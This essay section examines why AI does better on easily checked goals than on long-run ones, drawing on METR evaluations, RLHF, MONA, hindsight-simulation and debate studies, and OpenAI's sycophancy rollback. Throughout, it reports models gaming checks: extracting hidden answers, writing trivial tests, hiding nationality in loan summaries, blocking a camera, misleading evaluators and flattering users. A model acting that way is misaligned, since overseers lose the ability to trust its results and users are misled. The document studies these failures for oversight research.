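The law is less precise than the word "proportional" suggests, because neither ease of training nor verifiability has a unit of measurement. The law also covers only direct training on a task, not how much training on one kind of task improves an AI at another. If skill at easily checked tasks carries over fully to hard-to-check ones, an AI could serve both kinds of goals equally well without ever being trained on the hard-to-check ones.

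Much of the unevenness in AI systems' abilities is unrelated to how easily their results can be checked. Anyone can tell whether a cup of coffee is drinkable, yet METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's task horizon for making real coffee at only about two minutes. An earlier METR study found that task horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because of the models' poor vision.

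Results on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, are another reason not to attribute every low score to a failure of verification. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI agents in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and safety filters lowered some scores in biology and cybersecurity. In finance, the agents had to search through thousands of files for what they needed. The results show that AI performance is very uneven, but the fields differ in too many ways to tell much about the cause.

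### The same code under two kinds of check

METR has twice compared different ways of judging work on the same tasks. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged that all of them needed more work before the projects could use them.

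Four of those 15 had passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the original programmers took for a typical job. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The automatic tests were not designed to catch most of the remaining faults.

In a larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a piece of software, review 296 submissions by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. The submissions came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether models have fixed reported faults in real software.

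Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in human solutions that the projects had accepted in the past. The four maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests, and the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader.

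This is good evidence of a gap, because the code was the same and only the judge differed. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because each model had one attempt, without the chance a human programmer normally has to respond to the reviewer's complaints. METR also thought that better instructions might solve many of the problems, and the newest model in the study dated from 2025.

METR was much less sure whether the gap was growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

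Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from open-source projects sometimes reject good solutions, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured task horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat.

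Even when a goal is easy to check, people may only appear to be checking it. If the city rewards its AI for short permit times, the AI might close difficult applications and invite people to apply again. Angry applicants would probably alert officials within weeks. A similar trick with the levee's inspection reports could go unnoticed for decades.

### Research with a score and research without one

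Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 research tasks that were judged in very different ways. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Researchers had already built benchmarks for all ten.

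Five copies of the agent worked in parallel on each problem. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training the small model, and receive a score from three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so it fell to zero if any one benchmark did not improve. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

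The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the human ideas as a rough baseline. The size of the agents' advantage is uncertain, but it clearly came from being able to make many attempts and quickly learn which ones worked.

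Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage. They obtained the central research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent, and asked the papers' own authors to review what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate computing power for experiments.

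The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ideas. But they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and criticized badly chosen data and conclusions that did not follow.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
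|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise scores on known benchmarks | Answer an open research question |
| Judge | Automatic evaluation | Authors who had worked on the question |
| Attempts | Roughly 150 scored methods per problem | One final paper per question |
| Result | Better than the best human idea on seven problems out of seven | Two rejections |

The logs show where the agents went wrong. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, and neither started over when the results were disappointing. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Beforehand, twelve collaborators had given the agents a median chance of 30% of earning at least a weak acceptance. Most of those who answered also expected the engineering to fail, but it did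 not.

The lack of a check may not fully explain why the agents failed. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent rejected the paper every time. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, though they listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they could not use the reviews to improve the research itself.

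Verifier's law is consistent with this, because it concerns training, not how an AI uses criticism during a project. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train AIs to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raised that possibility but couldn't test it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

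Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which Kirgis and colleagues disclosed as a possible source of bias. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. The failures are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but newer models might still do better.

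METR's later results suggest that the gap had not closed by the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on evaluations of publicly available models in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that called for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

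### Whether progress carries over

A gap between how well AI serves easy-to-check and hard-to-check goals need not be permanent. If training on mathematics and code also improves an AI's judgment, its ability to serve hard-to-check goals may lag only slightly behind, and several results suggest this.

Kirgis and colleagues first ran their agents without extended reasoning, and the resulting papers were too poor to send to the reviewers. With more reasoning, the same model read the literature more thoroughly and wrote better, although the papers still failed. In 2025, METR noticed that its agent made decent progress on documentation and code quality even when it fell short, and thought these abilities might be improving about as fast as the ability to pass tests.

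OpenAI has reported a large gain on everyday tasks such as planning meals and choosing a kindergarten. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, scored 80%. About 100 users wrote the tasks and their rubrics. Astra scored 98% at managing volunteers preparing for a flood.

These tasks are much closer to ordinary human aims than programming puzzles are, so the improvement is some evidence that AI systems can serve such aims. But the company is reporting on its own product, and a rubric turns a vague aim into a list that someone can check today. For example, someone can use a rubric to check that a kindergarten has a free place and is near the parents' new home, but the parents won't know until next year whether their child is happy there, and they may never know whether it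 was the right choice.

Chen and colleagues provide a clearer example of improvement extending beyond the measure that produced it. They tested the retrained models in simulated conversations of up to five turns, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour and were not used to choose the methods. The retrained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison, but the improvement did not generalise when agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several. The city could therefore judge its AI's flood work by several signs, such as the state of the pumps, the amount of open land and the accuracy of short forecasts, because any one of them is easier to satisfy without making anybody safer. Each sign would still have to bear some relation to safety in 2080.

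The size of a gap also matters less if both abilities keep growing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends across several kinds of work that start from very different levels. METR (2026) found a long-run doubling time of 196 days for its main suite of tasks. An ability 40 to 100 times behind that grows at the same rate would reach the leading ability's current level after 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly three to three and a half years.

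A constant three-year delay in the AI's flood planning would hardly matter for a decision the city makes in 2060, but the flood plain could be full of houses by the time the planning caught up.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that AI's progress on real work is keeping pace with its progress on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Tasks inside a company are messier than benchmark tasks and depend more on background knowledge, so his comparison does not isolate the effect of how easy a task is to check. But if he is right about the trend, the gap between how well AI serves tidy and untidy goals is widening, and an AI's standard deviation in bits might be growing too.

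The evidence so far clearly shows that AI does better on work a machine can check than on work an expert has to judge. It is still unclear whether expert-judged work lags by a fixed or a growing amount of time, because the studies that best isolate the effect of the type of judge are too small to measure a trend.

### Long tasks and late results

METR's 50% task horizon, the most widely cited measure of AI progress, can give a misleading impression of skill at long-run goals. METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a human expert, records which tasks an AI completes, and fits a curve relating the two. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, which was about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had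 mixed results on the rest.

The figure doesn't measure how long the AI works, since models usually finish much faster than people do, or even how far ahead it plans. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, well specified and suitable for automatic grading. An AI that completes a 16-hour task may therefore learn within minutes of finishing whether it succeeded, a feedback delay closer to that of a permit than that of a levee.

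The estimates also become rough at the upper end. In January 2026, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, and it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November.

Very long horizons would be hard to interpret even with better tasks. One of the main researchers on METR's original study asked what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular guidance from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR's suite had no tasks that required back-and-forth with a person, so it could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

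Suppose the city's AI did have a three-year horizon and could manage building a levee from start to finish. Inspectors could check that the finished levee matched its specification, but not whether the specification was right for the storms of 2080 or whether the residents would have preferred to move.

Forecasts can test AI systems over any length of time, but nobody can score a forecast until its date arrives. Large language models have existed for less than ten years, so none has a record on questions that took decades to resolve. Testing a model on past events avoids the wait, but a model trained on accounts of a flood may recall it instead of predicting it. Accuracy over weeks or months is worth knowing, but Christiano called it dicey to extend such results to decades.

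The studies that compare tests with expert judgment do not fill this gap either. Long-run goals are hard to check because nobody can write down the standard exactly and because the results take years to arrive. These studies cover only the first reason, since a maintainer can judge a piece of code in one sitting and a reviewer can judge a research paper in a few days.

Chen and colleagues expect delayed feedback to matter even for problems that people can define. Their agents could try many methods because each took about half an hour to train, so an agent could fit at most 96 training runs into 48 hours. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than AI's other capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

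They suggest looking for easy, early measurements that predict difficult, later ones. The city's yearly check on the empty land beside the river is already one candidate. Keeping that land empty may make residents safer in 2080, but the check would be a poor predictor if the floodwater came from somewhere else. An AI could find many more such measurements than the city's engineers could, but someone would still have to decide which to trust before the flood had tested any of them.

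## What training experiments show about late or fallible feedback

An AI that learns by trial and error has to find out how one attempt went before it can improve on it. In ten years, it can make about 5.26 million attempts in sequence if each result takes a minute to check, about 260 if it has to wait two weeks to learn how a permit decision turned out, and ten if each result takes a year. If it has to wait until 2080 to learn whether the low districts stayed dry, it never gets a second attempt.

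Running many trials at once gives an AI more data from each round but doesn't make the round shorter. A thousand districts could each test a different drainage rule this year, but the next round couldn't start until this one ended. Yearly results may also contain very little information. If a serious flood has a 1% chance in any year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and a good levee and a bad one will then have the same record.

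Developers therefore train AI on feedback that arrives before the outcome. They can ask people to judge a plan in advance, simulate its results, or train on cases that finish quickly and hope the skill transfers to slow ones. If any of these substitutes works well enough, the city's AI need not be much worse at flood safety than at permits.

### Judging an answer on the spot

The usual way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare an AI's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then train the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

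Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes an AI more correct or only more convincing. One model, based on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Another, based on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote short programs and was rewarded by an automated check that stood in for the few simple tests people tend to run. The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

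| Task | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain why they missed more mistakes.

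Faults in the training setup may explain much of it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the code cut the texts so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the text. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

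So Wen and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the same fault makes it more relevant to long-run goals. A reward model that was never given the text resembles an official rating a flood plan in 2026. Both lack the facts that would settle the question and must go by how good the argument sounds. Even this lesson is uncertain, though, because when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but went back to the shortened texts, its accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as its reward rose. Missing facts may therefore stop an AI from learning the task without teaching it to deceive.

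### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

The judges in Wen and colleagues' study could have found the right answer with more time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where people judge badly because the consequences have not happened yet.

They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each scenario offered three products, such as televisions, and the shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred. In the baseline, standard RLHF, it made this choice straight after the conversation. In the new method, hindsight simulation, it was first shown how the purchase had turned out, for instance whether the television really had 8K resolution.

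The researchers also calculated how much the shopper truly benefited. A product that failed the requirement scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid, so 1 was the best possible result. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, trained on 10,000 comparisons with a standard reinforcement-learning method:

| When the simulated shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True benefit |
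|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Shoppers were delighted with the first chatbot, but they would have been better off ignoring it and buying nothing. It had learned to falsely claim that products met requirements. Results were similar with a different training method, and when the chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses.

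Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Straight after their decisions, people rated the chatbots trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and those trained on hindsight feedback 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of purchases made with the immediate-feedback chatbots and 23% of those made with the hindsight chatbots.

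A shopper who rates a chatbot's advice on the spot has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making her too hopeful. Hindsight simulation removes this incentive because the outcome comes from a model that need not see the conversation, so talking up the product can't improve the chatbot's score. This holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, which is why even simulating outcomes with the chatbot's own model worked fairly well.

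But removing the incentive to mislead doesn't make the simulation accurate. In this experiment, the researchers had written the list of features themselves, so simulating the outcome mostly meant looking up the answer. Nobody has such a list for the storms of 2080. If the simulation underestimates those storms, training will favour plans that look good at low water levels, no matter how honest the AI is about the plans.

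Liang and colleagues also proved that a longer simulation brings the evaluator closer to a perfect judgement. If she sees *N* steps ahead, her estimate of the difference between two AI policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹*R*/(1 − γ),

where *R* is the gap between the best and worst results possible in a single step, and γ is the weight she gives each step relative to the one before. The largest difference there could be is *R*/(1 − γ), so γᴺ⁺¹ is the fraction of it that may escape her. Suppose each step is a year and *N* is ten. If she gives each year half the weight of the previous one, about 0.05% may escape her. If she is patient and γ is 0.97, it is 72%, and she would have to see about 150 years ahead to bring it below 1%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people who care most about the distant future.

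### Approving each step in advance

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach by keeping later outcomes out of the training signal. They were concerned about reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. They wanted to prevent hacks that take several steps to set up, even when nobody can recognise them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for the reward it brings now plus the rewards it leads to later in the task. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion. The AI learns to choose the action with the highest

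*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training then gives the AI no reason to prepare a trick that pays off later, because the later reward never counts towards the earlier step. The AI can still work towards a distant goal if the overseer can tell which steps lead there.

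The researchers compared the two methods on three invented tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, it wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests the researchers had held back.

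In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the "correct" decision and her finances matched it 70% of the time. The model gained a point for each correct decision and lost one for each incorrect decision, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training it scored above 0.4, because it learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. With MONA it scored close to 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

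The third was a game on a small grid, lasting at most 50 moves. The AI was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game, but it could block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarised data that the DeepMind team released for a neural network playing this game. After ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA and a perfect overseer, it cheated 0% of the time and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

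### What advance approval costs

MONA performed better than ordinary training by the designers' own standards in all three tasks, but they had built each task so that the surprising plan was a cheat. A surprising plan can also be brilliant, like move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues, who give this example, think an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

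The MONA paper's theorems trace the loss in performance to the limits of the overseer's approval. If that approval equals the value each action would have under the best possible plan, MONA finds that plan. If it equals the value under some expert's plan, the AI does at least as well as the expert. The AI can therefore improve on the people who guide it, but it forgoes any advantage they can't foresee.

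In the grid game, the AI had to plan further ahead to do the task well as the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Even with large errors, some planning distance still worked without leading to cheating. But planning a little further can also make the result worse. In one three-step example of theirs, an AI that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

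Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had to learn from examples which moves led to the intended result and which led to cheating. In its best run, the AI never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The low figure probably reflects too little training more than a limit of the method, since this was a small pilot by one researcher with at most 3,072 training steps, and the original experiment used about a million. The pilot gives no evidence yet that a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

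Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for AI that people can no longer follow, rather than for today's systems, whose tricks people can usually catch and correct. They also warn against basing the overseer's approval on outcomes. When they rewarded each loan summary according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the AI again hid nationality in the summary's tone. They therefore think that, for future superhuman models, judging actions in advance will be safer than judging them in hindsight, as Liang and colleagues do. They would use other methods to catch single-step tricks such as flattery.

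The choice between the two depends on what an AI can corrupt. The shopping chatbot could mislead the shopper about a television but couldn't change the television's features, so the shopper could discover the truth in hindsight. In the loan task, the AI's summary shaped the decision that determined its reward. The city would resemble the shopping case if officials could measure the water in the streets themselves, and the loan case if they relied on inspection reports written by the AI.

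MONA suits goals whose early steps people already understand. For example, an engineer can approve of keeping riverside land empty without waiting for a flood. But an AI trained with MONA would have no reason to start a thirty-year project whose value its overseers can't yet see. If Christiano's argument about plans nobody can check is right, a rival trained on results might start one.

### Helping a weaker judge

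Hindsight and advance approval both need a competent judge, so researchers have looked for ways to let a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger model.

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. In consultancy, the usual baseline, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A council that asks one AI about the levee is in the same position as a judge questioning a consultant, unless it gets another AI to argue the other side.

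Recent results are mixed and depend heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate, to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Human judges improved. In one setup, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The rise was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and the fall was not significant (*p* = 0.068).

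AI advisers may also help some judges more by cooperating than by debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the method did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. Apparently, the weakest judge found an agreed chain of reasoning easier to check, while the stronger judges could learn something from the disagreement. Agreement is only useful if the advisers haven't made the same mistake, and two AIs with similar training might well do so.

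*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games for supervising a stronger AI, including debate, the party game mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a given gap in skill, the weaker side succeeded most often in debate, but success rates fell in all four games as the gap widened. This trend is unfavorable for a council facing a strategist far better than itself.

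The interactive-proof approach accepts or rejects a claim based only on whether it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If the checks are independent and each lets a false claim through at most 20% of the time, a false claim passes all five of a series of five at most about 0.03% of the time. The council could use such checks to test whether the levee has the height and materials its AI reports, but it cannot check today how high the water will be in 2080.

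Decomposition has a similar limit. In iterated amplification, a version of it that Christiano and others proposed in 2018, an AI learns to answer a hard question from the combined answers to easier ones. "Will this levee protect the district?" could become questions about the soil, the pumps, the number of residents and the tides in 2080. People can answer some of these now, but the answer about the tides takes as long to check as the answer to the original question. Mistakes in the parts also add up, as they do along a chain of delegates.

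### Training on the labels of a weaker model

Weak-to-strong training relies on transfer, the third substitute for a late result. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a large model on those labels, and for comparison they train another large model on correct answers. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

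PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy when trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 80% and 90%, training on the small model's labels has recovered two-thirds of the gap between weak and ceiling. The large model does better than the small one because those labels brought out some of the ability it already had.

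This is encouraging for long-run goals if the student knows more about floods than the officials who label its plans. But the size of the gap matters here too. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a 2025 test of one such method, a 7-billion-parameter student gained significantly more from a teacher of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters.

Researchers can calculate the ceiling only for questions with known answers, so nobody could say today how much of the gap an AI had recovered on flood safety in 2080. The city could measure how much of the gap it recovered on next year's river levels, but applying that result to later decades would again require assuming that it transfers.

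### How late the outcomes really were

The long-run outcomes in these experiments were mostly invented, and the delays were very short:

| Experiment | What stood in for the outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Answers and program tests that already existed | None |
| Liang and colleagues | A simulated purchase | None in training, and a single session for the human shoppers |
| Farquhar and colleagues and Heath | A later step in an invented task | One step, or up to 50 moves |
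| Debate and similar methods | Questions with known answers | None |
| Weak-to-strong training | Labels known to be correct | None |

*ReLiveGym*, a 2026 test of AI agents, comes closer to real delay. Its agents make commitments during a replay of weeks of real events, and they learn how earlier commitments turned out as those events settle. In one version, a separate process adds the day's results to each agent's memory, including its number of false alarms. In another, three agents start together, and each day only the commitments of the agent with the best record so far count. A third approach rewrites the software around the agent based on its results. This helped only when a strong model such as GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting, which used up the budget.

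With replay, an agent can go through weeks of recorded events without anyone waiting weeks. But replay, like the city's old river records, can't show what would have happened under a plan nobody tried.

None of these experiments trained an AI on a goal whose outcome took years to observe. A developer who wanted to reward today's models for results five years away would have to wait until 2031, and by then much better models would probably have replaced them. The experiments therefore can't settle whether an AI that learned from quick or simulated results would choose well when the real result is decades away.

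Researchers could run a partial test using old projects. They could train an AI on the first-year inspection reports of levees built in the 1960s, then ask it which ones were still sound forty years later. They would have to make sure that its training data did not include the outcomes, and that the surviving records included the levees that failed.

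## What users approve of now and what serves them later

Companies that run AI assistants can get feedback from real users instead of simulating shoppers. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and a few write back later about how the advice turned out. But most of this feedback arrives within minutes, so it is better evidence of whether users liked an answer than of whether it helped them.

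When an answer pleases someone and later harms her, the AI may have failed to do what she wanted, or what she wanted may have been unwise. If a student asks for the answer to a problem and gets it, the assistant has done what she wanted, even if she later fails the exam. If she had asked the assistant to teach her, the same reply would have failed her. An AI that followed requests more closely would help a student who asks for teaching, but to help one who asks for answers, it would have to aim at what she would want on reflection.

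### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

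For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for the rest, the frank answer earns the higher reward, 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for 60%, the flattering answer does, 7.2 to 6.8. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though quality counts for more than approval.

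Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used it. The trial was a poor safeguard, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will earn them in a trial too. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and later called that the wrong decision.

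This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs signal, so the signal is only a likely cause, and it did not report how many users were harmed. A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it may not help with false beliefs that people stay satisfied with for years.

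The model clearly didn't do what OpenAI intended, since the company's written rules discourage sycophancy. It is harder to say whether it did what its users intended. Someone who asks if her business plan is any good usually wants an honest answer, and empty praise doesn't give her one. But if she is furious with her brother, she may have wanted the model to agree with her, and it did. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these cases.

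### Conversations people like and may regret

Flattery is visible in the reply itself, so OpenAI could spot it over a weekend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that depends on what people believe or do afterwards. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. A single conversation seldom shows what a person values, so they mainly measured whether the conversation had the potential to disempower her.

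They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of harm from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates:

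| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe. For actions, "severe" meant that someone had handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

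More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Sharma and colleagues accept that their rates are not precise.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Where Claude might distort someone's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Nobody in the conversation could check the answer, as in Christiano's example of inaccessible information, Alice's thoughts, whereas a programmer can run the code. But conversations about code also involve fewer personal values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

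Sharma and colleagues also applied this method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually made a judgement or taken an action against their own values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations better than average.

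Nobody in this data rated the same conversation twice, so we can't conclude from it that people like such advice at first and dislike it later. The classifier also recognised regretted actions partly from expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", so low ratings almost follow from the definition. Liang and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence of a change of mind, because shoppers gave ratings both before and after learning how their purchase had turned out.

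The false beliefs are more troubling, because the person giving the rating may never discover the mistake. Training on hindsight feedback can't correct a mistake that the rater still hasn't noticed when giving that feedback.

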